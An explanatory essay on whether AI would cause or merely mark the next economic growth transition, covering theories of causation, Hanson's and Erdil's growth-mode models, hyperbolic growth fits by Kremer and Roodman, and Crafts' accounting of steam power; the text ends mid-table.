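# Whether AI Would Cause the Next Economic Growth Transition, and How to Put a Probability on It

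## Causing a growth transition and marking one

A growth transition is a lasting, severalfold increase in the growth rate of world output (also called gross world product), which is the total the world economy produces in a year. Histories of the world economy usually include two such transitions. The first came with the spread of farming, which began about ten thousand years ago, and the second with the Industrial Revolution, a little over two centuries ago. Some forecasters expect a third, and many of them expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause it. They are making two claims, that growth will speed up again and that AI will be the reason, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

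Over long periods, growth is easier to grasp as a doubling time, the number of years output takes to double. An economy growing at 3.5% a year, roughly the present pace, doubles in about 20 years. At 30% a year, which some authors use as the threshold for "explosive growth", it would double in under three years. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson fitted a series of exponential curves to estimates of world output over two million years. He called each long stretch of roughly steady growth a growth mode.

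| Growth mode | Doubling time in Hanson's fit | Growth per year (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 230,000 years | 0.0003% |
| Farming | about 860 years | 0.08% |
| Industry | about 15 years | 4.7% |

The hunting figure depends on very rough estimates of prehistoric population, and a different fit in the same paper gives an industrial doubling time of 6.3 years. Researchers also disagree about whether these are separate modes or parts of one long acceleration. For now, we need only the orders of magnitude.

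Very few inventions have changed the growth rate. Hanson's essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which Finney (2004) reposted on a mailing list, names writing, cities, printing presses, steam engines, electricity and radio among the changes that happened within a growth mode without altering its growth rate. Steam's place on that list is contested, but it is hard to deny that a technology can transform daily life while only helping the economy keep growing at its usual pace. Hanson admitted that nobody knows exactly what raised the growth rate in the past.

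### Atomic bombs and the industrial age

A marker of a growth transition, in the sense used here, reliably appears with the transition without having caused it. The forecaster Ege Erdil expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of the mental work that people do, to mark the next phase of growth whether or not it causes that phase. Erdil distinguishes marking from causing by comparing AGI to atomic bombs, which belong to the industrial age although they did not cause the Industrial Revolution. Industrial growth paid for the physics laboratories and enrichment plants that made the bomb possible.

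The comparison with atomic bombs illustrates the difference between a cause and a marker, but the two will be much harder to tell apart for AGI. Atomic bombs arrived more than a century after the Industrial Revolution began and do nothing to raise output, so nobody credits them with causing it. AGI might arrive within a few years before or after a transition, and it has an obvious way to raise output.

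AI could be related to a transition in at least four ways. In the simplest, AI is the main cause. Hanson's essay makes an early version of this argument. He estimated that about 70% of world income pays for human labour, and machines have so far mostly made that labour more valuable, so slow population growth has held back economic growth. That limit would remain without AI, but machines that could do almost every task would lift it, because factories can make them as fast as the economy needs.

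AI may instead be one of several joint causes. Suppose AI systems can design a factory in an afternoon, but growth takes off only once robots are cheap enough to staff the factory and electricity is plentiful enough to run it. All three are then causes, and there is no obvious way to say what percentage of the transition is due to AI, because the transition would not happen if any one of them were missing.

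The order could also run the other way, with AI as a product of faster growth. Hanson thought in 2004 that AI software might be centuries off, and that "uploads", detailed computer simulations of scanned human brains, would probably come within about half a century. An economy of uploads that doubled every few weeks could fit generations of research into a few calendar years, and AI software would presumably come out of it. AGI would then appear almost on top of the transition and have done nothing to start it. (Hanson's ordering looks dated now that AI software has moved so far ahead of brain simulation, and one could object that an upload is itself a kind of AI. The example needs only some fast-growing economy that gets there without AGI.)

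AI and faster growth might also have a common cause, such as cheap computing, and rise together without either causing the other. Hanson noted that computer hardware had for decades doubled every one to two years, far faster than the economy. Cheap computing could speed up growth by itself, through simulated chemistry, better logistics and ordinary automation, while the same chips let laboratories train an AGI.

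A chart of world output with the arrival of AGI marked on it might look much the same in all these cases. The order of events would be of limited help in telling them apart. In the illustration in Hanson's essay, world growth is 6% in 2040, and the first year's rise is no bigger than an ordinary fluctuation. Growth then reaches 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043 and 50% in 2044. An observer could easily misdate the start of the transition by a year or two, and there is no agreed date for the arrival of AGI.

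### Would growth have sped up without AI?

To distinguish causing a transition from marking one, we have to ask what would have happened otherwise. The philosopher David Lewis built an influential theory of causation on questions of this kind in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives his basic definition: when two distinct events both happened, the later one depends causally on the earlier one if it would not have happened without the earlier one. To judge what would have happened without the earlier event, Lewis considered the possible worlds most similar to ours in which that event did not happen. In these worlds, history matches ours until just before the event, a small departure prevents it, and everything afterwards follows the usual laws of nature.

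A cause and its effect must be distinct events. A person who had not said hello would not have said hello loudly, but saying hello does not cause saying it loudly, because these are not two events. Describing the coming transition as "the move to an economy run by AI" makes the same mistake, because it makes AI the cause by definition. The transition has to be identified by the growth rate alone.

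Testing whether AI caused a growth transition requires holding the past fixed. If cheap computing produces both AI and faster growth, the right procedure is to leave the chips in place, imagine that AI research fails anyway, and ask what happens to output. Lewis ruled out reasoning backwards from a missing effect to a missing cause, so we can't argue that without AGI there could not have been such cheap computing, and therefore no boom.

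The answer also depends on how much the counterfactual removes. "No AI" could mean that AI systems stop improving next year, or that nobody ever wrote a program that learns from data. The second would also remove much of modern software and make AI look more important than the first would. Lewis's preference for counterfactuals that depart little from the actual world favours the first.

A cause also does not have to guarantee its effect. In one of the Encyclopedia's examples, someone turns up a dial, which raises the chance that a bomb will explode, and the bomb explodes. Turning the dial was a cause, even though there was a small chance the bomb would have exploded anyway. Lewis handled such cases by asking whether the chance of the effect would have been much lower without the cause. This is the version to use for a transition that has not happened yet, since no one can say for certain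 what the economy would do with or without AI.

### A second assassin

The simple test fails when there is a backup cause. In the standard example, two assassins aim at a dictator. A shoots and kills him, and B, seeing A shoot, does not. A plainly killed the dictator, but the death does not depend on A's shot, because B would have killed him if A had not.

Suppose that AI starts a growth transition in 2045, and that without AI some other technology would have started one in 2075. On the simple test, AI did not cause the world to go through a transition, because it would have gone through one anyway. Lewis revised the test to look for a chain of events in which each depends on the one before. The bullet in mid-air depends on A's having aimed, and the death depends on the bullet, since by that point B has already held back. No such chain connects B to the death. Similarly, a chain would connect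 AI to the transition through the laboratories and factories that AI systems were operating in 2045, but no chain would connect the other technology to it.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl reach the same verdict by a different method. They describe a situation as a set of variables, with equations for how each responds to the others, and ask whether changing the suspected cause would change the outcome while certain other variables stay fixed. Halpern's later version of the definition allows those variables to be fixed only at the values they actually had. If we hold fixed the fact that B did not fire and remove A's shot, the dictator lives. Similarly, if we hold fixed the fact that no rival technology arrived and remove AI, growth stays at its old rate, so AI counts as an "actual cause", meaning a cause of this particular event.

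That seems the right answer for a historian looking back from 2100, but it ignores that the rival was only thirty years behind. A forecaster needs to account for that, and can do so by putting a date in the question. AI is then the reason a transition happened by 2060, since there would have been none by that date without it, but not the reason one happened by 2080, since the rival would have caused one by then anyway.

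Much therefore depends on how soon another technology would cause the transition if AI did not. Hanson suggests that a faster mode may become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. If so, scale is the main cause, and another technology might set off the transition soon after AI would have. But he found it hard to sketch a comparable acceleration from new energy sources or space colonies, because people spend so little of their income on energy and land compared with labour. On that reasoning, there may be no other technology that could take AI's place.

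### Short circuits and chains of causes

AI has its own causes, including chips, electricity, investors' money and the text that people wrote and laboratories used for training. On Lewis's definition, causation passes along a chain, so whatever caused AI also caused what AI caused. Historians often explain events this way, and could trace an AI-driven transition back to the Industrial Revolution. Some philosophers deny that causation always passes along a chain. Either way, AI can have causes and still be a cause of the transition. It would only mark the transition if chips caused the growth by a route that did not pass through AI.

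In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), the philosopher J. L. Mackie gave an account of causation that suits such tangled cases better than a simple counterfactual. In his example, a short circuit sets fire to a house. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. It was not sufficient either, since nothing would have burned without flammable material nearby or with a good sprinkler overhead. But the short circuit, the flammable material and the missing sprinkler were together sufficient, and the other two would not have been sufficient without the short circuit. Mackie called the short circuit an *inus* condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a set of conditions that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

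In Mackie's notation, A is an inus condition of a result P when "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A alone nor X alone is sufficient. Let P be a growth transition and A be AI that can do most human work. X is everything else this route requires, such as power, chips, robots and laws that permit their use. Y stands for every other route. On Mackie's analysis, saying that AI caused the transition usually means making four claims: that AI is at least an inus condition, that it was present, that X was present, and that no other complete route was present. A sceptic can dispute any of these. Someone who expects regulation to block AI from most jobs disputes the third, and someone who expects uploads to arrive first disputes the fourth.

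If AI and a rival each provided a complete route to the transition in the same year, neither would meet that last condition. Lewis thought such ties have no clear answer, and it would be unwise to demand one from a forecaster.

Another of Mackie's examples applies to AI. A cricket team's wicket-keeper, who is also a good batsman, is injured during a match. He cannot bat, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either of these alone would have lost the match, so neither was necessary for the defeat, but the injury that caused both was. Similarly, AI might raise growth both by replacing labour and by speeding up research. If either alone would have been enough to cause the transition, an analyst who tests the channels one at a time will find that neither was necessary and may wrongly conclude that AI did not cause it.

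Mackie also explains why people would single out AI and not electricity, though a transition might need both. He argued that a causal question assumes a background, which he called a causal field, and that the cause is whatever makes the difference within it. "What causes influenza?" has one answer for people in general and another for people already exposed to the virus. If the field is a world that already has power grids, chip factories and research laboratories, AI may be the difference between 3% growth and 30%. The grids, factories and laboratories also count as causes if the field is the whole of human history.

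### What "transformative" already assumes

The best-known definition of transformative AI already includes causing a growth transition, so it can't settle whether AI would cause the next one. The definition comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) applies the term to AI that "precipitates", or causes, a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. If transformative AI exists in this sense, the probability that AI caused a transition is 100%, but this follows from the definition and adds no information about the world. The uncertainty is in whether any AI meets the definition.

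Karnofsky saw that this left much to judgment and added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways. It can do all the work of human scientists in developing another technology that people later credit as the main driver of the transition. It can perform, at about the cost of human workers, the tasks behind most full-time jobs or over half of all wages as of 2016. Or it can itself be the main driver, for instance as surveillance or weapons technology. The second option requires only ability, so an AI could meet it while laws or a shortage of machinery kept growth where it was. Neither definition strictly implies the other, but Karnofsky thought that AI meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the short one, which is an empirical prediction that such AI would cause a transition.

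His clause about AI scientists also covers cases where AI causes the transition indirectly. If AI researchers invented a cheap way to build almost anything, historians might credit the invention, but AI would still count as transformative.

The size of the change is also hard to define. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what would count as a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) complains that most people who encountered the definition took it to mean something much smaller, on the scale of a so-called fourth industrial revolution. The term has lasted nonetheless, and Open Philanthropy's *AI Program Update* (2025) renamed the organisation's AI programme "Navigating Transformative AI".

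Definitions of AGI, by contrast, concern what a system can do. *Making AI Inevitable*, by the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), defines AGI as AI that matches or surpasses human-level intelligence across a range of tasks. Fisher and Severini treat whether such AI would transform society as a separate question, and find experts deeply divided on it. A forecast of transformative AI by some date therefore includes a growth transition and its cause, while a forecast of AGI by the same date does not, though the two are easy to confuse.

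### Three probabilities

A forecaster should distinguish three probabilities: that a growth transition happens by a given date, whatever its cause; that AGI exists around the time of the transition; and that AI causes the transition.

"Around the time" needs careful interpretation, because an AGI could cause a transition even if it arrived decades before the change showed up in growth statistics. Muehlhauser points out that developments in AI could lock in a transition well before its effects arrive, just as the effects of the Industrial Revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, when most of them were still to come.

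The probability that AI causes a transition is at most the probability that a transition happens, but it can exceed the probability that AGI is present, because AI short of AGI might be enough to cause one. One of Karnofsky's examples is a system that reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments. It could lack many other human abilities and still speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

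In practice, people usually think AGI is more likely to accompany a transition than to cause one. Erdil found it very hard to imagine a transition that AGI did not accompany or soon follow, but he gave AI only about a 65% chance of being the cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives a transition this century a 40% chance and, if one happens, a 95% chance that AGI is present and a 60% chance that AI is the cause. The chance of a transition with AGI present is then 38%, and the chance of a transition that AI causes is 24%. Quoting 38% as the chance that AI transforms the economy would overstate that chance by more than half.

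## What the long record of world growth implies

Two past transitions are little evidence, but a forecaster can still ask how often growth has changed pace and whether another change is due. Researchers read the long record in two ways. Some see long periods of steady growth separated by changes of pace. Others see growth that has been accelerating for ten thousand years, with farming and industry as bumps on a single curve. The two readings give very different odds for the coming century, and only the second comes with a simple theory of why growth speeds up.

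### Hanson's sum of exponentials

Any series of world output that goes back thousands of years is a reconstruction. Hanson based his on figures from the economic historian Brad De Long, who combined estimates of population and income per person. Most people lived near subsistence until recently, so the early output figures mostly reflect population, and Hanson measures output by the number of people it could keep alive. He replaced De Long's figures for dates before 10,000 BC, which he regarded as forty-year-old speculation, with two newer ones. The earlier one, based on genetic evidence, is for two million years ago, when the world population was about ten thousand. The finished series has 54 points.

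He then fitted a sum of exponentials to it:

output = a₁·2^(t/T₁) + a₂·2^(t/T₂) + a₃·2^(t/T₃) + a₄·2^(t/T₄)

Here t is time, each T is a doubling time and each a is a starting size. All the terms are present from the beginning, but a fast-growing one can start so small that it has no visible effect for a million years before it overtakes the others. Taken literally, this is a strange picture of history, because it implies that the process behind the Industrial Revolution was already under way among our ape-like ancestors, as Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*.

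Hanson needed four terms, and he found one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, hard to interpret. It seemed to be there only because the change from farming to industry was too gradual for a simple sum. So he tried a more flexible way of combining two terms x and y, which economists call a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) form:

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

With a = 1 this is an ordinary sum. A large a makes the change from one mode to the next abrupt, and an a close to zero makes it very slow. Three terms were now enough, and the best fit had a = 2.4 for the arrival of farming and a = 0.094 for the arrival of industry. Farming therefore replaced hunting fairly sharply, while industry grew gradually alongside farming.

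| Mode | Start, simple sum | Doublings of output, simple sum | Start, CES fit | Doublings of output, CES fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2,000,000 BC | 8.7 | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 4700 BC | 7.5 | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Unnamed (58-year doubling) | 1730 | 3.2 | none | none |
| Industry | 1903 | over 6.3 by 2000 | 2020 | over 9.2 by 2000 |

A mode "starts" here when its term becomes the largest, which is why the CES fit puts the start of industry in 2020. Both fits miss the data by under 2% on average, compared with 10% for the best single accelerating curve, which reaches infinity in 2004.

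Hanson projected the next growth mode by assuming that it would speed up growth by about as much as earlier modes had, and would begin after a similar number of doublings. In the CES fit, each new mode's doubling time was roughly 150 to 240 times shorter than the last. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by factors like these gives a new doubling time of one to two and a half weeks.

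The projected dates were less consistent. The simple sum gave 1963, 2032 or 2066, depending on which earlier growth mode the present one was assumed to resemble. The CES fit, which Hanson preferred, gave 1976 or 1996, both already past when he wrote. Counting the doublings differently gave 2067 and 2075. His projected growth rate also changed as he revised the paper. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) projected a doubling time between one month and four years, while the abstract of the December 2000 version describes it as "measured in days".

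Hanson tested the method by fitting both forms to the data up to 1900 and projecting growth over the twentieth century. Output grew 37-fold. The simple sum projected 35-fold growth, while the CES fit projected 22-fold because it put the industrial transition forty years too late. He concluded that such fits estimate growth rates better than dates, which limits their use for forecasting when the next transition will come.

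### Erdil's count of doublings

In 2022 Erdil used Hanson's figures to look only at how many times output doubled before each growth mode ended, ignoring growth speeds and calendar dates. He took 8.9 doublings for hunting and 7.5 for farming, and estimated that the industrial mode has lasted about 10 so far.

Suppose a mode ends at a constant rate of λ per doubling, however long it has already lasted. The number of doublings in a mode then follows an exponential distribution. The probability density of ending after n doublings is λe^(−λn), and the chance of lasting longer than n doublings is e^(−λn).

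Nobody knows λ, so Erdil gave each possible value a prior weight proportional to 1/λ. This is a standard choice for an unknown rate, and it treats a rate between 1% and 10% as exactly as likely as one between 10% and 100%. Multiplying the prior by the evidence from the three modes gives

(1/λ) × λe^(−8.9λ) × λe^(−7.5λ) × e^(−10λ) = λe^(−26.4λ)

The last factor on the left is there because the industrial mode has gone ten doublings without ending. To find the chance that it lasts x more, we average e^(−λx) over all values of λ, using these weights. The integral of λe^(−cλ) over all positive λ is 1/c², so the average is (26.4/(26.4 + x))², and

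chance of a transition within x more doublings = 1 − (26.4/(26.4 + x))²

In the formula, 26.4 is the total number of doublings in the record and the exponent 2 is the number of transitions. The formula gives a 14% chance of another transition within two more doublings, or about forty years at the present pace, and a 29% chance within five, or roughly a century.

Erdil also tried a Pareto distribution, which allows for some modes that last enormously longer than others. In this version the logarithm of n + 1 follows an exponential distribution, so the same derivation works with logarithms in place of doublings. The 26.4 becomes ln 9.9 + ln 8.5 + ln 11, or 6.83, and

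chance of a transition within x more doublings = 1 − (6.83/(6.83 + ln((11 + x)/11)))²

This gives 5% for two doublings and 10% for five. The median wait is about 175 doublings, by which time output would have grown by a factor of more than 10⁵². Erdil preferred the exponential version because a distribution that gives serious weight to hundreds or thousands of further doublings probably violates physical limits. The objection is fair, but it applies mainly to the far tail. A forecaster could cut off the tail and still believe that modes vary more in length than the exponential version allows.

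His text also gives a median of about 7 more doublings, where the formula gives about 11. The 7 comes from the shortcut of assuming a rate of exactly 10% per doubling, which makes the median wait ln 2/0.1, or 6.9 doublings. But two transitions in 26.4 doublings is a rate of 7.6%, which has a median of 9, and the rate might well be lower. Averaging over that uncertainty moves the median to 11. The formula is the better guide because it uses all three modes and allows for uncertainty about the rate.

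| Assumption | Within 2 doublings | Within 5 doublings | Median wait in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, unknown rate | 14% | 29% | 11 |
| Pareto, unknown exponent | 5% | 10% | 175 |
| Fixed rate of 10% per doubling | 18% | 39% | 7 |
| Exponential, with Hanson's 58-year mode counted as a third completed mode | 19% | 40% | 7 |

The last row uses the doublings from Hanson's simple sum, plus one for the growth since 2000. The table includes this row because the number of past transitions affects the result more than any other input, and that number depends partly on how one chooses to draw the curve.

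The assumption that a mode is equally likely to end in any doubling is also debatable. If it were true, the chance of two completed modes having lengths as similar as 8.9 and 7.5 doublings would be only about 9%. Perhaps modes do tend to last about eight doublings, as Hanson's projection supposed, in which case the present one is overdue to end, but two observations are too few to settle this. Erdil tried a more flexible distribution (the gamma) and found that it made little difference.

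A mode could also end without growth speeding up. Both completed modes gave way to faster growth, so the calculation doesn't account for a mode that ends in stagnation or collapse. Anyone who thinks those outcomes are plausible should treat the 29% as the chance that the industrial mode ends within five doublings, and assign only part of it to a growth transition.

Erdil also used the two cases to estimate how much warning to expect. Each transition was quick compared with the doubling time of the growth mode before it. Farming arrived over thousands of years, when output had been doubling every 230,000 years, and industry arrived over a few centuries, when output had been doubling about every 900 years. He put the warning at less than half a doubling time, which today means less than ten years. If he is right, ordinary growth this year is almost no evidence against a transition in the 2040s.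 But his estimate is based on only two cases and assumes that warning times shrink in proportion to doubling times.

### One long acceleration

The rival view is older. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an equation for world population that Roodman writes, in effect, as

growth rate of y = s·yᴮ

where y is the size of the population (or, in later work, the economy), s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth depends on size. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, a bigger world grows faster, and y reaches infinity on a definite date.

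A quantity can reach infinity in a finite time if each doubling takes half as long as the one before, which is what B = 1 implies. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) illustrates this with an imaginary world that starts with 100 million people and takes 1,000 years to double. The next doublings take 500 years, 250 years and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into the first 2,000 years.

Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted their equation to two thousand years of population estimates and calculated that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day is now five weeks away, and world population is growing by about 1% a year. The equation described the past well but failed soon after publication, when birth rates began to fall across the world.

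The economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism in 1993. He assumed that each person has the same small chance of coming up with a useful idea, and that everyone can use an idea once it exists, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people. He also assumed, as Malthus argued, that population grows until income is back at subsistence, so better technology leads to more people. Together, these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to its size, which is von Foerster's equation with B = 1. Kremer fitted his model to population figures from a million years ago to 1960, and in one version estimated B at 1.22.

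Roodman's paper is the most careful work on this side. It dates from June 2020, although it reached a public preprint server only in May 2026, and its data end in 2019. Earlier researchers had mostly fitted a smooth curve to the data and treated deviations from it as error. Roodman instead built chance into the growth process. In his model, a plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy, and the new size affects all later growth. He could therefore calculate a distribution of possible histories and judge how surprising the real one was.

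Roodman's preferred fit uses world output from 10,000 BC, with one figure per decade after 1950. It puts B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. The median date for infinite output is 2047, with a standard error of eight years. The fitted probability that output never explodes is about 10⁻⁶⁹. Roodman knew that infinite output is impossible and called the outcome crazy. He took it as a sign that something the model leaves out would become important before output became infinite.

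The dates depend on the choice of data. Using the series from a million BC, with annual figures after 1950, moves the date from 2047 to 2060. Ending the preferred series in 2000 gives 2031, and using De Long's figures with the same cutoff gives 2022, which has already passed.

A bigger problem is that growth has not followed the curve. Roodman checked where each observation fell in the range his model predicted from the previous one. The observations for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were progressively higher in the range, which means the model underpredicts growth during the Industrial Revolution. Those since 1960 have been progressively lower, so it overpredicts growth over the past sixty years.

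Ignoring random shocks, a curve of this kind has a growth rate of 1/(B × T) when it is T years from reaching infinity. For 2019, 28 years before 2047, the formula gives about 6.5% a year, more than double that year's actual growth. For 2026, it gives almost 9%.

Defenders of the continuous view use Kremer's mechanism to explain why growth stopped accelerating. Ideas raised output, output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The economic researcher Tom Davidson, in a report for Open Philanthropy, dates the break in this loop to about 1880, when richer societies began having fewer children. On that account, growth should have stopped accelerating soon afterwards, and it has been roughly constant since about 1900. This is a good explanation, but anyone who accepts it must give up Roodman's equation as a forecast, because the equation reaches infinite output in 2047 only if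 the loop is intact.

Roodman was less sure that the slowdown is permanent. In Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, he notes that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation. He also argues that steady growth is harder to explain than accelerating growth. Standard economic models produce a constant growth rate only because economists assume that some input, such as population or technology, grows at a constant rate. When every input depends on output, growth almost always explodes or dies away. In one of his simulations, economic activity uses up natural resources, and accelerating growth turns into a crash. He concludes that the world economy is less stable, in both directions, than the last two centuries suggest.

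### How much of the early record is real

Both views rest on figures that are partly guesswork. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel found that Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He concluded that growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this continued an older trend.

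The long series agree with one another, but they are not independent. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), Angus Maddison's standard output series relies heavily on one population atlas for all dates before 1500, and De Long's series builds on population figures from Kremer, who used the same atlas.

Hanson's replacement figures for prehistory may be no better than the ones he rejected. Roodman notes that genetic evidence indicates the size of the population that left descendants, which could be much smaller than the number of people alive. He also found an apparent error in the source of Hanson's other early figure. The source reports a total of half a million people, but its area and density figures multiply to nearly ten million.

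The bad data change Erdil's result surprisingly little. If the hunting mode began with 125,000 people instead of 10,000, it contains between three and four fewer doublings, and the chance of a transition within five doublings rises from 29% to 33%. But the bad data do make it harder to choose between the two views, because that choice depends on whether growth was speeding up between the arrival of farming and about 1500.

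Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who favours continuous acceleration, showed how fragile that evidence is in his exchange with Garfinkel. Suppose the world economy grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold between 10,000 BC and the year 1. That is far too much, so growth must have been slower in the earlier period. But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low, and the economy only doubled between then and 1500, the same reasoning gives a 100-fold increase before the year 1. That is believable, so there would no longer be evidence of acceleration. One widely used database puts the uncertainty for the year 1 at plus or minus 75%.

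Garfinkel also fitted a version of the equation to population data only up to 1700. His estimate of B had a confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for exponential growth. Roodman replied that Garfinkel was often testing whether B equals 1, as in Kremer's theory, when any value above zero is enough for growth to accelerate without limit. Roodman is right about the mathematics, but an interval that includes zero doesn't show that B is above zero.

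### Separate modes or a single curve

Because the early data are so weak, much of the argument is about which view to favor by default. Christiano favored the single curve because it is simpler. Roodman's model has four adjustable parameters, while each of Hanson's fits has eight, and extra parameters make almost any curve fit better. Christiano also pointed out that growth has risen gradually since 1500, the period with the best data, and that three clean exponentials describe this rise badly.

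Garfinkel gave more weight to what historians know about how people lived. Farming societies depended on plants and animals for nearly all their energy, had almost no organised research, and kept most people poor and uneducated. Industrial societies differ in all these respects, so a different growth rate would not be surprising. Christiano answered that a long list of differences is an argument for gradual change, unless something made them all change at once. Garfinkel thought the changes did happen within the same few centuries and probably triggered one another, though he admitted that the usual accounts of how they did so are never quite satisfying.

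A similar dispute followed Erdil's estimate in March 2022. Erdil asked how a model of ever-faster growth could explain two centuries of roughly constant growth in income per person in Britain and the United States. A critic replied that British growth had not been so constant. Income per person went from £2,300 in 1800 to £4,900 in 1900 and £24,400 in 2000, so it grew about twice as fast in the second century as in the first. The critic granted that a hyperbolic curve would have implied a fourfold rise in the growth rate.

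Erdil had more trouble with the British figures from before 1800. Total output there grew by about 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781, enough to double in a little over a century, while other farming societies took a thousand years or more. If industry was a separate mode, it is hard to say whether it had begun by then. Erdil was inclined to date the start of the change to the first half of the seventeenth century, partly because of a sharp break in British income per person around that time. He later saw that total output has no such break and that the English Civil War might explain the one in income. He conceded that the figures were evidence for a smoother model and that the picture was less clear than he had thought.

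He kept his estimate, though he agreed that a simple sum of exponentials describes the transitions themselves poorly and that a hyperbolic model might well fit the overall record better. But he would not trust a hyperbolic model to predict whether growth will change pace dramatically within the next few doublings. He thought one tuned to fit the recent slowdown was especially risky for forecasting the next fifty or a hundred years.

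Another commenter made the more basic objection that two transitions can't establish a law. Calling them "phases" suggests a common process, but they may be unrelated events that happened to raise growth. Erdil agreed that his essay had not justified the word, but answered that every forecast needs some model, and that the usual one, in which growth continues at its recent average, fits the past ten thousand years worse than his does.

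The 29% is a reasonable answer, and the formula already includes much of the uncertainty. Given two transitions in 26.4 doublings, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 18% per doubling, and the 29% is an average over that range. The formula leaves out the possibility that no stable rate exists. That should make a forecaster less confident in the 29%, but it is no reason to move towards zero. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. Christiano summarised what the history implies about another acceleration as "maybe, maybe not", and he thought even that was an important correction for people who assume the future will resemble the last few decades.

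### What the record can show about cause

Counting doublings doesn't show what causes a transition. Erdil's formula contains three lengths and a prior, so it would give the same 29% if computers had never been built. That figure is the chance of a transition from any cause. On this evidence alone, the chance that AI causes one within a century is therefore at most 29%. Erdil's view that AI would probably be the cause comes from separate reasoning about technology.

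In Hanson's version, a new mode begins as a small part of the economy that already grows at the new rate, so one could look for such a part before the transition. He noticed that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took about a century to double. The industrial mode in his simple sum has the same doubling time, which weakly suggests that science caused the change. But he also observed that small, fast-growing activities are common and nearly always slow down as they reach the limits of the wider economy. And as Erdil noted, nobody in 1400 could have identified industry this way, because it was not yet growing unusually fast.

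The continuous view is more informative about cause, because Kremer proposed a driver of growth. His theory predicts that among societies with no chance of exchanging technology, those that started with more people would have advanced faster. This prediction does not depend on the shape of the world curve. Kremer checked it and found the pattern he expected, and Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* quotes his discussion of these societies. There are only a handful of them, but comparing them gives better evidence of cause than any curve fitted to a single world history.

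Erdil objected that industry began in Britain and the Netherlands, which had far fewer people than China or India. This is a serious problem for using population to explain where a transition starts, but a smaller one for the claim about the world as a whole, since ideas could travel between these places. Garfinkel had a more fundamental doubt. From his reading on the history of agriculture, he suspected that before 1800 new ideas contributed less to growth than Kremer's theory requires, and that clearing land and spreading existing crops contributed more.

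If Kremer is broadly right, growth stopped accelerating because people stopped turning higher output into larger families. AI systems that can do research might make up for the slower population growth, since a richer economy could build more of them. The feedback loop between output and the number of researchers would then restart, and AI would be a cause of the next transition because the loop would not have restarted without it. The historical record can support the claim that more researchers mean faster growth, but it contains no case of machines doing the research.

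## What caused the farming and industrial transitions

Steam power is the best-measured candidate for a technology that caused a growth transition. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. A century later, British growth had clearly sped up, and steam supplied about nine-tenths of the country's mechanical power. Economic historians know roughly how many engines there were, what they cost to run and which other power sources could have replaced them. No comparable records survive for the first farms, so most of the evidence on what causes a growth transition comes from the industrial one.

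### What steam added to British growth

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts measured the effect of steam with growth accounting, a method that divides measured growth among its sources. In its usual form,

output growth = (capital's share × growth of capital) + (labour's share × growth of labour) + TFP growth

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of combined labour and capital. Its growth can't be observed directly, so economists calculate it as the output growth left after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, puts British output growth in 1780–1831 at 1.7% a year. Capital grew by 1.5% a year and has a weight of 0.4, so it contributed 0.6 percentage points. Labour grew by about 1.3% a year and has a weight of 0.6, so it contributed another 0.8 points. That leaves only 0.3 points for TFP growth, even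 though the spinning mule and the steam engine became famous in this period.

Crafts then isolated the part that came from steam. A new technology can raise output per worker in two ways. Firms invest in the new machines, which gives each worker more capital, and the machines improve, so the same service costs less. Crafts measured the second effect by the social saving, which is the resource cost that a technology saves. He calculated it by multiplying the fall in the cost of steam power by the amount of steam power in use.

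His figures for stationary engines (the kind in mills and mines) between 1870 and 1910 show how this works. A horsepower of steam cost £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910, in 1900 prices and counting coal, labour, interest and wear. Britain had 9.66 million steam horsepower in 1910, which would have cost £37.7 million more a year at the 1870 rate. This social saving was 1.84% of national output, or about 0.05% a year of growth over the forty years. Horsepower per worker also rose by 3.9% a year, and income from engines was 2.2% of national income, so investment in engines added 3.9% × 0.022, or 0.09% a year. Stationary engines therefore added 0.14% a year to growth. Railways, which ran entirely on steam, added another 0.07%.

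| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|
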